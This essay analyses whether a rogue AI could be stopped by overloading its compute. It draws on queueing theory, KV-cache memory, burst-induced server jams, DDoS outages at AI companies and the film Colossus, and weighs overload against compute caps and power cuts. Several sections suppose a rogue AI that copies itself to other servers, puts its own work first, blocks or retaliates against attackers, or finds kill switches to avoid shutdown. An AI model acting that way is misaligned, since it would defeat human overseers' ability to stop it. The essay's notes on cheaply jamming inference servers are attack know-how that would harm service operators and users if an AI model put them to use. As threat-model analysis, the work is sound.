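# Whether a powerful AI can be defeated by overloading its computation

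## How an AI uses its processors, and what overload does to it

Every AI system runs on physical processors, which can do only a limited amount of work per second. People might therefore try to stop a powerful AI that acts against human wishes by giving it more work than its hardware can handle. Attackers already do this to websites with denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target's resources and cause outages (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2024). An AI that answers requests over the internet can be overloaded in the same way, and each request takes much more computation than serving a typical web page.

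Compute means the processing capacity a system gets from its chips, their memory, and the power and network links that keep them working. A system's capacity is the most work it can finish per second. Overload begins when work arrives faster than the system can finish it, so waiting times grow or some work gets dropped. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend.

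### Many requests on one chip

The best-known AI systems are language models, which read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Inference means running a trained model.

Inference has two phases. First the model processes the prompt, and the chip can work on its tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. Then the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that this second phase makes poor use of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of this work. For each token, the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, but it does little arithmetic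 with them.

Batching avoids much of the waste. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to advance many requests by one token each. Newer serving programs also update the batch after every token, so a waiting request can immediately replace a finished one. The chip may be working through a few dozen conversations at once, though each user sees only their own.

Memory usually decides how large the batch can get. For every token of a conversation the model keeps some intermediate results, in a store that engineers call the key-value cache; without it, the chip would have to recompute them at each new token. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the cache for one request, in bytes, as

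2 × L × H × D × S × b

where L is the number of layers in the model, H the number of attention heads that store keys and values, D the length of the vectors each head stores, S the number of tokens so far, and b the bytes per stored number. The 2 covers one key and one value. For a typical model with 70 billion weights (L = 80, H = 8, D = 128, b = 2) this comes to 320 KiB per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens then takes about 40 GiB, half of everything that an H100, a common data-centre GPU, can hold. A hundred conversations of 32,000 tokens need about 1 TiB between them. A chip can therefore run out of memory while its arithmetic units still have time to spare.

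An AI's capacity depends on its software as well as its hardware, so it can't be worked out from the number of chips alone. Kwon and colleagues found that earlier serving programs filled only 20 to 38% of their cache memory with actual tokens, largely because they reserved room for the longest answer each request might produce. Their own program, vLLM, allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, and it did two to four times as much work with no added delay.

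### The simplest queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, relates load to delay. In its simplest model, tasks arrive at an average rate of a per second and one server can finish m per second. As long as a is smaller than m, the average time a task spends in the system, waiting included, is

W = 1/(m − a)

With a server that finishes 100 tasks per second (m = 100), the formula gives:

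| Tasks arriving per second (a) | Average time in the system (W) | Average number of tasks in the system (a × W) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 9 |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 |
| 100 or more | no steady state | grows without limit |

Delay rises little as load increases, until the load nears capacity, when it rises sharply. Increasing the load by a tenth, from 90 to 99 tasks per second, makes the delay ten times as long. An attacker therefore doesn't need to supply the whole load, because a busy service already carries most of it.

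Above capacity the formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows by the difference between the arrival rate and the server's capacity. If 110 tasks arrive each second and the server can handle 100, the backlog grows by 10 a second and reaches 36,000 after an hour. A task that joins the line at that point waits six minutes. If arrivals then fall to 50 per second, the backlog shrinks by 50 a second and clears in twelve minutes.

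All of this assumes that tasks arrive at random and independently of one another, that the time each one needs also varies at random, and that there is one server, which refuses nothing however long the line grows. Real services break these assumptions. The average delay, though, is the same whether the server takes tasks in turn or divides its capacity equally among them, which is closer to what batching does. The assumption that the server refuses nothing matters most for an attack, since operators can drop less important work and keep the rest moving.

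The model also takes m as given, and for a language model m depends on what the requests contain. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026) calculated m from memory use in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*. They add up the cache space that a request occupies at each processing step, from the first piece of the prompt to the last token of the answer. In one of their tests, prompts and answers each averaged about 800 tokens. By their formula, such a request uses about 1.08 million token-slots, where a token-slot is the space for one token during one step. The chip, an older A100 running a small model, had room for 131,000 tokens and took 0.037 seconds per step, so it supplied about 3.5 million token-slots a second. Dividing that supply by the amount each request uses gives 3.26 requests per second, compared with a measured rate of 3.39.

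The threshold appeared on the hardware much as the theory predicts. At one or three requests per second, the queue seldom held more than five requests. At five per second, it grew steadily for as long as requests kept coming. Eight chips together finished 26.7 requests per second, close to eight times the single-chip rate. But when Nie and colleagues switched to questions about long documents, one chip finished only 0.61 per second. The same chip can therefore be overloaded by four short requests a second or by one long one. Long answers use especially large amounts of memory because they take more steps and the memory held grows with each step. By the same formula, doubling the answer to an 800-token prompt from 800 to 1,600 tokens multiplies the footprint by about 2.7.

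### Service, weights and agent

A queue has a server, but it is not obvious what the server would be for "the AI". The term can refer to the public service that answers requests, the stored weights, or an agent, which is a program that uses a model to pursue a goal over many steps, running code and calling other software. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, and the running process, and they note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at the same time.

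Overload directly affects an AI's public service, and ordinary demand can cause it without an attacker. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens, before it answers), demand used up the available compute and disrupted the service, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*. They attribute the disruption to heavy traffic and an underestimate of how much compute the reasoning would need.

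A model's weights are files on a disk, so they have no queue of requests to overload. According to CISA, floods of traffic affect whether people can use a system but are unlikely to affect the integrity of the system or its data. The weights can also outlast the service that uses them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring them back. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* places that retirement under the same policy. If a model can be restored after deliberate retirement, it can certainly be restored after a temporary flood of requests.

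Agents are the hard case because an agent isn't tied to a particular piece of hardware. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as one AI mind, observes that a single GPU can process several conversations in parallel, and that successive inputs in one conversation may go to different servers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) identifies an instance of an agent by its user, history, memory and tools, and cautions that instances may not correspond to separate pieces of hardware. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen running instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and gives the ease of copying as one reason the answer is unclear.

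The effect of overload depends less on the philosophical answer than on where the agent runs. If an agent sends its requests to a public service, they queue with everyone else's, so flooding that service delays its next step. The flood doesn't affect an agent that runs its own copy of the weights on other machines. An agent with access to several sets of machines might shift its work to whichever is free, or combine them. Anyone who wants to overload a rogue agent first has to find out where it runs, which may be most of the difficulty.

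Even an agent stalled by overload may lose only time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial design that separates the loop that calls the model, the workspace where the agent's code runs, and the log of everything that has happened. When the loop crashes, a new one reads the log and carries on from the last event. Anthropic built this to survive crashes and doesn't discuss overload attacks, but such a log would presumably also let an agent resume its work after a long stall.

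### Slowed, stopped or removed

Defeating an AI by overload could mean several things. The mildest is delay, where the AI does everything it would have done, but later. A stronger one is a standstill, where tasks wait so long that the AI finishes nothing useful until the load ends. The strongest is removal, which leaves no copy that a person or program could restart.

The queue formula describes delay, and its breakdown at a = m corresponds to a near standstill, at least for a service that refuses no tasks. It doesn't describe removal of the AI. The usefulness of a delay depends on what people do with it. Six extra minutes per task would barely affect an agent whose plan runs over weeks, but might give an engineer enough time to cut off its access.

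Recent experiments on servers for AI agents show that a burst of traffic can leave a server jammed after the burst stops, whereas overload normally ends once the server clears its backlog. The jam comes from the key-value cache, which the server keeps between an agent's calls to avoid recomputing the same growing conversation each time. A burst brings in more conversations than memory can hold, so the server discards older caches and has to recompute whole conversations when those agents return. This slows every session, so sessions stay open longer while new ones keep arriving, and more conversations compete for the same memory. In the formula, the burst lowers m until it falls below an arrival rate that the server used to handle easily.

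Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, replayed recorded coding sessions on a pair of H100 GPUs. The server recovered within twenty minutes when they raised arrivals by a third for ten minutes, but it did not recover when they doubled arrivals for the same length of time. After the doubling, the typical wait for a first token rose from about 0.2 seconds to about 60, and over the following hour the server delivered 17 useful sessions, 88% fewer than the 138 in an undisturbed run. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, ran twelve pairs of tests with identical ordinary traffic, adding a five-minute burst to one run in each pair. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst stayed degraded to the end, more than an hour later. Both runs degraded in two pairs, and neither did in the remaining pair. When they switched the cache off, a burst left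 only a backlog, which the server then worked through.

Other mechanisms can keep a jam going. The best known is the retry, where a program resends a request that has timed out. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier collection of 22 failures that outlasted their cause, drawn from 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them.

An attacker can cause an hour of disruption with ten minutes of effort, but there are three reasons to discount these results. First, ordinary sessions kept arriving after the burst ended, and in simulations by Lu and colleagues, a server in the same jammed state recovered once arrivals were light enough. Second, whoever controls the server can clear the jam quickly. In one of Lu and colleagues' hardware tests, ending the sessions left over from a burst restored service within two minutes. Huang and Liu found that turning away new sessions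 seldom helped, but suspending some of those already in progress rescued every collapsed run within six minutes. Third, the jammed servers never stopped completely, and those in Huang and Liu's tests kept working at about half their normal rate.

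## Three answers to the question, and the arguments for each

In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, based on D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, programmers try to stop a hostile computer by overloading it. Colossus, which controls the American nuclear arsenal, discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine called Guardian, and the two governments let the computers exchange data. When the governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country, and the governments restore it. Colossus later announces that it has fused with Guardian. Programmers try to overload it with a modified version of an ordinary test program, but the attempt fails and Colossus has them executed.

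Accounts of the film suggest that Colossus survives because it discovers the plan to overload it, rather than because of any capacity gained by merging with a second computer. *The Forbin Project*, a synopsis from the film channel Turner Classic Movies, says that Colossus learns of the plan and orders the execution of two technicians. In the version told by Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024), a personal blog, Colossus detects the overload immediately. An online essay titled *Colossus* describes the merger as one of data banks, which needn't add any processing capacity. In the novel, the main plot against the computers is to disable the warheads slowly during routine maintenance, and Colossus detects that too.

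The programmers' plan rests on assumptions that a real attempt would share, although a film is not evidence about real computers. They disguised the overload as a maintenance test because they needed Colossus to accept it without noticing the attack, since it could retaliate. They also had no off switch to fall back on. *Evil AI @ The Movies*, a tongue-in-cheek guide to villainous computers, contrasts Colossus with HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has a fail-safe that lets an astronaut deactivate its higher functions. Colossus has no fail-safe, and it sits inside a mountain with its own nuclear reactor.

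The three main answers are that overload would stop a powerful AI, that a capable AI would withstand it, and that taking away the AI's compute would work better. These answers overlap. Overload might stop a weak agent on one rented server but fail against a stronger one, and someone who expects overload to fail may favour taking compute away for that reason.

### Overload would work

In its strongest form the argument runs:

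1. At any moment, an AI has a finite capacity.
2. People outside the AI can give it work that it has to process.
3. When work arrives faster than the AI can finish it, the AI's own tasks wait or get dropped.
4. People can supply enough work to exceed the AI's capacity for as long as they need to.
5. Therefore, people can stop the AI by overloading it.

The claim that any AI has finite computing capacity is hard to dispute. Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, would still be limited by computation and physics. Better software can raise capacity, as vLLM did, but can't make it infinite.

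The claim that the AI has to process outside work is much less certain. The best argument for it is that an AI can't act in the world without taking in information from it. An agent that trades, negotiates or breaks into computers has to read messages and web pages written by other people, and it may be unable to predict how much computation an input will take until it has started processing it. It could shut out all input, but then it couldn't see the effects of its actions, and for many plans that would be nearly as bad as being overloaded.

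To supply enough work, the attackers only have to fill whatever capacity the AI's own tasks leave spare, and they may get more work out of the AI than they put in. The work an attack causes divided by the work the attacker puts in is called amplification. For example, a short question takes very little work to send but can lead a reasoning model to write thousands of tokens.

Even if every premise holds, overloading the AI would only halt it, not remove it, so people would still have to use the time to do something more permanent.

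Few people defend the argument outright. According to proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious ai* (2021), Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, has proposed "philosophical landmines", problems hard enough to halt an AI forever. Unlike a flood, they rely on difficulty rather than volume. They are only one of five approaches in a letter he is writing to a future AI, and others try to persuade the AI that cooperating with humans is in its interest. Turchin expects the danger to come from a young superintelligence, which might help his case because a young AI would probably have had less time to gather compute.

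The other closely related idea comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers digital vermin, hypothetical self-copying programs released to take compute away from a rogue AI, but he doubts that they could compete with a powerful one. He thinks AI tools of this general kind are more likely to work than the paper's other two options, a global internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, but he still calls the tools highly speculative.

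Security research is good evidence for a narrower claim, that an AI service can run out of capacity. Zhang and colleagues, whose account of DeepSeek's overloaded service appears above, treat heavy resource consumption as a threat to language models that people want to keep running. But the operators of such a service want it to answer requests from the public, and a rogue AI might not want to answer them.

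### A capable AI would withstand it

The opposing argument starts from what the AI could do in response:

1. A capable AI chooses which tasks run on its compute, and can refuse or postpone the rest.
2. It can obtain more compute.
3. It can act against the people or machines that send the load.
4. Any one of these abilities could be enough to keep its own work going.
5. Therefore, overload would not stop a capable AI for long.

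The ability to refuse work is the most familiar of the three. When ordinary services are overloaded, their operators already drop less important work, a practice called load shedding. Huang and Liu rescued their jammed servers in a similar way. An AI that controlled its own servers could presumably do the same, and its choice would be easier than a company's because it wouldn't have to keep any requests from strangers.

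Obtaining more compute is a bigger step. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and expects that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any servers it could reach. The current setup is weak evidence for that prediction because companies chose those data centres and installed the models there. Copying also requires suitable machines. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That is more than one H100 chip can hold, so a new copy would need at least two to run. Compressing the weights would reduce this, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. An AI that spread to ordinary office computers might gain little useful capacity, even if it reached many of them.

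The AI could act against the source of the load simply by blocking an address. It could also break into the attackers' computers or threaten people, as Colossus does. Vermeer worries that if people build a kill switch into digital vermin so they can remove the vermin afterwards, the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

This argument risks being circular. If "capable" means able to refuse work, gather compute and fight back, then a capable AI withstands overload by definition, and we learn nothing from the argument about any AI we might face. Vermeer openly makes similar assumptions, positing a rogue AI that has deep access to key systems, can survive without human maintainers, and is globally distributed or likely to become so. These assumptions are sensible for worst-case planning, but they aren't evidence that an AI with superhuman reasoning would also have those powers. Colossus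 could retaliate because people had given it missiles, and a system without them would have needed another way to do so.

People hold this view with very different degrees of confidence. Vermeer mostly writes about what a clever AI "might" manage. The most confident people believe a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, a belief that Vermeer and Heitzenrater associate with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and argue against. But an AI could withstand an overload without being omnipotent, as long as it could turn work away or add capacity faster than its opponents could increase the load.

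### Taking compute away would work better

The remaining answer accepts that compute is finite, but draws a different practical conclusion:

1. An AI can't run without chips and power.
2. People can cap or cut off the AI's access to them.
3. A limit, once in place, needs no continuing effort, while an overload lasts only as long as someone supplies the load.
4. An AI can decline a task, but it can't decline a power cut.
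5. Therefore, people should withhold or switch off compute instead of trying to fill it.

The argument covers two different measures. One is a compute cap, a limit set in advance on the compute an AI may use, which restricts how capable the AI can become. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses such limits in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "stunting". The other measure is switching machines off once something has gone wrong, which interrupts whatever the AI is already doing.

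The best argument for cutting an AI's power instead of overloading it is that the AI can't refuse. To overload an AI, people have to get work past its defences, and a more intelligent AI should be better at spotting work it doesn't want. A chip without power does nothing, however intelligent the software on it, and the people cutting the power don't need to know which tasks the AI is running or how it ranks them.

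The claim about continuing effort is too strong, because someone has to make sure that the AI hasn't found other machines and that nobody has quietly restored the power or raised the cap. The contrast with overload is also weaker than the premise suggests, since a short burst can leave a server jammed long after it ends. It would be fairer to say that an overload has to grow whenever the AI's capacity grows, whereas the work of enforcing a limit depends on how many places the AI could get compute from.

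An AI can't refuse a power cut, but it might copy itself elsewhere beforehand or make people afraid to act. In the film, the governments cut the link between the computers, and the computers use missiles to force them to restore it. In the novel, the designers had given up control before any crisis began. Kirkus Reviews quotes the book's description of a machine set up so that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it has started.

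Vermeer gives the argument qualified support. If authorities can identify specific targets, he thinks they would do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region than to use an electromagnetic pulse. He doesn't assess power cuts in detail because his paper covers measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States could take alone at short notice. He concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. He also argues that governments would have better options if they planned and coordinated before a crisis than if they acted alone during one. His analysis supports withholding compute early, but gives much less reason to expect that withholding it late would work.

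### Where the answers part

A simple condition shows how these disagreements fit together. Let C be the AI's capacity and L the load from its own tasks. Let A be the work per second that attackers spend, k the amplification they achieve, and s the share of their work that the AI accepts. Work then arrives faster than the AI can finish it when

L + s × k × A > C

so the attackers have to spend more than (C − L) / (s × k). Suppose that the AI's own tasks take up 90 units of work per second and that the amplification is 20. These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is:

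| Situation | Capacity (C) | Share accepted (s) | Attackers must spend more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accepts everything | 100 | 1 | 0.5 units per second |
| AI accepts one part in a hundred | 100 | 0.01 | 50 units per second |
| The same, after the AI doubles its capacity | 200 | 0.01 | 550 units per second |

**Whether the AI must accept the work.** In the example, if the AI filters out 99% of the incoming work, the attackers must send a hundred times as much. The attack is even harder than this suggests, because the condition describes only the total load, not which tasks are delayed. If the AI always runs its own tasks first, the attackers' work fills the spare capacity, the rest waits, and the 90 units go ahead as before. Overload can succeed only if the AI can't tell the attackers' work from work it needs, or must spend a great deal of effort telling them apart.

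The outcome may depend partly on which side runs out of resources first. Attackers who need half a unit per second can probably keep going for weeks, but at 550 units per second they would be using more than the AI's entire capacity. They also have to pay for machines and electricity, while an AI running on stolen compute doesn't. But Vermeer observes that a rogue AI might have to gather compute from scattered devices despite their owners' defences, while its opponents could use whole data centres. He is discussing programs that would hunt down and delete the AI, but the same imbalance would help anyone trying to overload it.

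**Whether the AI can add compute**

Doubling the capacity in the example means an attacker must create eleven times as much extra load, because the AI was already using most of its capacity and nearly all the new capacity is spare. But if the AI immediately filled the new machines with its own tasks, it would be as close to its limit as before, until it chose to drop some of them. The time it takes to add compute also matters. If people need an hour to disconnect the AI, machines it could acquire next week won't help it.

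**Whether people can enforce a limit.** If people cut the AI's capacity from 100 units to 45, it can do at most half of its own work, regardless of the amplification or the filter. But the cut has to apply to all the compute the AI can use. Turning off one of two equal data centres halves the capacity only if the AI has no third site to move to, so the people enforcing the limit, like the attackers, need to know where the AI runs. They also need physical or legal control of those places, which a flood sent over a network doesn't require. If some of the machines are in a country that won't cooperate, overload might still reach an AI that nobody can switch off.

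## Whether a flood of requests could exhaust a large AI

The simplest way to overload an AI is to send it a very large number of ordinary requests at once. Ordinary demand alone has disrupted several AI services this way.

### Outages at AI companies

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its assistant was the top-rated free app on Apple's US App Store. That day its website went down. KSL's *DeepSeek hit by cyberattack as users flock to Chinese AI startup* reports that the outages were the company's longest in about 90 days. Shortly after midnight in Beijing, DeepSeek (2025) announced on its status page that it was limiting new registrations because of "large-scale malicious attacks", though existing users could still log in. The company announced a fix three times before closing the incident on 8 February.

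DeepSeek didn't describe the attacks, but the security company NSFocus did. According to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025), NSFocus detected one wave a day from 25 to 27 January, lasting 35 minutes on average, against DeepSeek's application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. NSFocus also saw two waves against the chat service, and when DeepSeek moved to a new network address on 28 January, the attackers targeted that address too. NSFocus sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to make them sound serious, but it did give the starting times to the second.

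Attacks of that length can't easily account for a shortage that lasted weeks. In early February DeepSeek stopped letting API customers buy more credit, citing a lack of server resources. Reuters' *DeepSeek temporarily suspends API service top-ups* (2025) attributes the previous two weeks of server trouble to high traffic from worldwide interest. Sales resumed after nearly three weeks, but a company representative warned that server capacity would still be short in the daytime (The Japan Times, 2025). A daytime shortage suggests ordinary users, since an attacker could send requests at any hour. Zhang and colleagues also blame the disruption on launch traffic, but this is weak evidence because they cite only a post on Binance Square, a cryptocurrency exchange's social feed, apparently from the day before DeepSeek mentioned any attack. Most likely the attacks worsened service during a week that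 was already bad, while popularity caused the longer shortage.

AI companies have also run short of capacity in 2026. On 21 January, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave some users errors and slow responses for almost an hour and a half. Anthropic had allocated too little compute to meet demand, according to its *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026). On 30 July, some conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT failed for about as long. OpenAI (2026) traced the failures to a lack of capacity for the processing that some conversations required.

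The cause of another outage is less clear. Claude's consumer apps went down on 2 March, after a week of what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand". Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports that the number of free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since October. Anthropic mentioned the demand in its statement about the outage but did not explicitly say that it was the cause.

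All of these outages affected people trying to use a public service. We can't tell from them whether the company's own work slowed down, which would be more relevant to a rogue AI.

### Traffic and work

Most of the traffic that NSFocus described would never have reached a model. It came mainly from reflection attacks, in which attackers send small queries to other people's servers and forge the victim's address as the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The replies can fill the victim's network connection, but they aren't prompts, so no GPU has to process them.

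Network engineers measure floods in bits, packets or requests per second, because different equipment fails under each. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters web traffic, reports that attackers sometimes combine a high packet rate with low bandwidth, or the reverse, to exploit different weaknesses. The load on a language model depends on how many tokens it has to process and how long they occupy memory, which the usual network measures don't show.

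A small amount of network traffic can demand a lot of computation. The older A100 chip that Nie and colleagues tested could finish about 3.4 requests per second, with prompts averaging about 800 tokens. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, each prompt is about 3,200 bytes long. Five prompts a second would overload the chip but use only 0.13 megabits per second. A home internet connection that can send 100 megabits per second could carry almost 4,000 of these prompts a second, enough to occupy about 1,150 such chips. These estimates ignore the extra data that networks add to each message and assume the service accepts every prompt.

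That assumption matters a great deal for the largest attacks. In December 2025, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices, mostly Android televisions in this case) sent as many as 205 million web requests per second, according to CyberInsider. If every request had been a prompt like those in the test, answering them would have taken about 60 million A100s. But a request that a filter discards uses none of the model's computation. Attackers with a large botnet have far more bandwidth than they need to overload a model, but they have difficulty getting their requests accepted.

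### Keeping a flood away from the model

**Filtering** comes first, usually on machines far from the model. The largest publicly disclosed denial-of-service attack peaked at 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025 and lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems detected and blocked it automatically (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). In its report for the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) gives its network capacity as 500 terabits per second across more than 330 cities, so the record attack amounted to about 6% of the total. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second that quarter, down from 805 the quarter before. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they make it hard to believe that raw traffic alone would overwhelm a well-defended AI company.

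Replies from a reflection attack are fairly easy to discard because the victim never requested them. Prompts that resemble ordinary questions are much harder to filter, particularly if they come from accounts with a normal history.

**Rate limits**, which cap how many requests one user or account may send in a given time, deal with some of the requests that get through. The size of a flood then depends on how many accounts the attackers control. If each account can send one request a minute, a flood of 1,000 requests per second takes 60,000 accounts. A cap on tokens is stricter than a cap on requests because it also covers long answers. DeepSeek's limit on registrations would have helped here by making it harder for attackers to get around a rate limit with new accounts.

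**A maximum queue length** keeps the backlog from growing indefinitely. Suppose a server finishes 100 tasks per second, holds at most 20 at a time, and refuses new ones when it is full. If 1,000 tasks arrive each second, the server is almost always full, but a task that gets in takes only about 0.2 seconds. But the server refuses nine tasks out of ten, regardless of who sent them. If 50 of the 1,000 come from genuine users, only about five get through. A filter that removed 99% of the hostile tasks would leave fewer than 60 arrivals per second, and nearly all the genuine users would get their answers.

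**Load shedding**, where the operator drops less important work, helped end an overload of ChatGPT on 10 February 2026. OpenAI reported that a group of servers running GPT-5.2 for paying customers hadn't fully recovered from an earlier reallocation of machines, which left less spare capacity than the engineers expected. Morning traffic exceeded that spare capacity. The engineers began shedding load, moved compatible capacity from elsewhere, and started more copies of the program that serves the model. The disruption lasted about 105 minutes.

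**Adding servers** is slower and can go wrong. During the February incident, OpenAI assigned some incompatible capacity to the overloaded group and then had to remove it, which caused a second, brief disruption. The adjustments also caused trouble for users of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan. An AI that managed its own servers might react faster than a team of engineers, but it would still need suitable machines to add.

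Automatic defences have an advantage over manual ones because most attacks are short. Cloudflare found that 96% of network attacks in the third quarter ended within ten minutes, so an operator who needs an hour to add servers will often be too late to help during the attack. But Cloudflare also warned, in its report on the first half of the year, that even a short burst can cause routing trouble and application timeouts that take hours or days to resolve fully.

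### Work that goes first

An AI that always puts its own work first doesn't need to keep out the whole flood. Suppose that its own tasks arrive at an average rate of h per second, and that the server interrupts whatever else it is doing as soon as one appears. The outside tasks then have no effect on how long the AI's tasks take. The formula for the simple queue still applies, but it now counts only the AI's own work:

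W = 1/(m − h)

If a server finishes 100 tasks per second (m = 100) and 10 of the AI's own tasks arrive each second (h = 10), W is 1/90 of a second, or about 0.011 seconds. The table compares this with W for a server that gives every task equal priority.

| Outside tasks per second | Average time for the AI's own tasks, equal standing | Average time for the AI's own tasks, own work first |
|---|---|---|
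| 0 | 0.011 seconds | 0.011 seconds |
| 80 | 0.1 seconds | 0.011 seconds |
| 89 | 1 second | 0.011 seconds |
| 1,000 | grows without limit | 0.011 seconds |

The result doesn't depend much on instant interruption. If the server has to finish an outside task before starting the AI's own, the average rises to about 0.021 seconds when the server is always busy, and a larger flood doesn't raise it further. Longer outside tasks would cause longer waits, but a language-model server can change its batch after each token, so it could set an outsider's conversation aside almost at once.

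Two of the 2026 outages affected only some users. Anthropic's March outage affected consumers but not businesses that had built Claude into their own systems. On 30 July, some ChatGPT conversations failed while OpenAI's public API kept working. Separate machines or priority for some customers could explain this. In Anthropic's case, the fault might also have been only in the consumer apps. Paying does not guarantee protection, since the servers that were overloaded in February were reserved for paid plans.

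Whether priority protects a rogue agent depends on who controls the servers. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights on its own servers can put its work ahead of the flood of requests, but on a public service the operator sets the order. People would probably most want to overload an agent with its own servers, because an operator that finds a rogue agent among its customers can close the account.

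### What a flood could still damage

If the AI's own work has priority, a flood of requests can slow that work only by reducing the server's capacity, m, or by increasing the amount of work the AI has to treat as its own, h.

Filtering reduces m when it runs on the same machines as the model. Suppose that checking a request takes a thousandth of the work of answering it. On the server in the example, the AI's own tasks leave 90 units of capacity per second, so checking a flood of 90,000 requests per second would use all of it. That is 900 times as many requests as the server could answer, but botnets have sent far more. Moving the checks to separate machines protects the model, and the attackers have to overwhelm those machines instead.

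These attacks sometimes succeed. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) covers a report by Netscout, another company that sells protection, which recorded more than 9.1 million attacks in the first half of 2026. Firewalls, and the load balancers that distribute requests among servers, can run out of resources while the network connection still has room. Floods of billions of packets per second have also overwhelmed components inside routers that lacked protective measures, which can cut off networks that were not targets. Anyone trying to stop a rogue AI this way would have to expect to harm bystanders.

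Defences against floods of requests can also interrupt a service. On 23 July 2026, a maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in and out of one region. After service began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks caused a second disruption, according to OpenAI (2026). The whole incident lasted almost seven hours, much longer than the February overload.

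A service can also fail at a shared part outside the model. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI found that an overloaded component for authorising ChatGPT requests had locked users out, and that automatic retries made the overload worse. In another, the company's cloud provider took one copy of a database offline for maintenance, which shifted its load to the remaining copies, and OpenAI found that retries had again multiplied the traffic. OpenAI (2026) also reported that a routing mistake on 14 July sent too many web users to a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it for about 40 minutes. An attacker who finds a weak shared part can overload it with much less traffic than it would take to fill the GPUs. But a rogue agent running on its own machines has no customers, so it would be unlikely to depend on a customer login system.

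Memory is a more serious weakness, because giving an agent priority for processor time doesn't help much if outside conversations have already pushed its key-value cache out of memory. If the agent's conversation is very long, recomputing the cache could take longer than its next step. Reserving memory for the agent as well fixes this, but leaves less for everyone else.

Overloading the power supply looks less promising. Data centre designers normally plan for the extra electricity that busy chips draw, so a flood of requests would be likely to cause a power failure only if they had planned badly. A power failure would stop the AI's own work, whatever its priority.

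The network may be the best target. If a flood of requests fills an agent's internet connection, the agent can keep computing but may be unable to send orders or read replies. This would nearly halt an agent that needs the internet for every step, but would barely affect one that is analysing data it already holds.

A flood of messages could raise h if the agent had to read them. Suppose an agent negotiates by email and treats every message as its own work. If the flood raises h from 10 to 95 tasks per second, the average time per task rises from 0.011 to 0.2 seconds, and once h reaches 100 the backlog grows without limit. The agent could keep h down by reading only a sample of its messages, but it would miss some that mattered.

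### What it would cost

Flooding an AI service with requests is expensive if the service charges for its output. If a large service could produce 100 million output tokens per second and charged $10 per million, buying all of its output would cost $1,000 a second, or $86.4 million a day. The operator could spend that money on more chips.

Attackers would only have to buy the capacity that ordinary customers leave unused. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them received 50 answers a week, averaging 500 tokens, the service would produce about 50 million tokens per second on average. That would use half of the imagined capacity, and attackers would have to spend about $43 million a day to fill the other half. If ordinary use rose to 90 million tokens per second at the busiest hour, they could fill the rest for about $360,000 an hour, which many companies and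 any government could afford.

These usage figures and the price are assumptions, but the comparison helps explain why popularity causes so many outages. A company plans its capacity around expected demand, and a surge of genuine users can exceed that capacity without an attacker spending any money or a filter blocking the requests.

Attackers could try to avoid paying by using free accounts. If a free account gets 20 answers of 500 tokens a day, producing 50 million tokens per second would take 432 million accounts, which is more than a third of the number of people who use OpenAI's products each week. Attackers would need fewer accounts if they stole ones with higher limits or sent inputs designed to make the model do excess work. The operator could also turn away paying customers, as DeepSeek did when it stopped selling credit.

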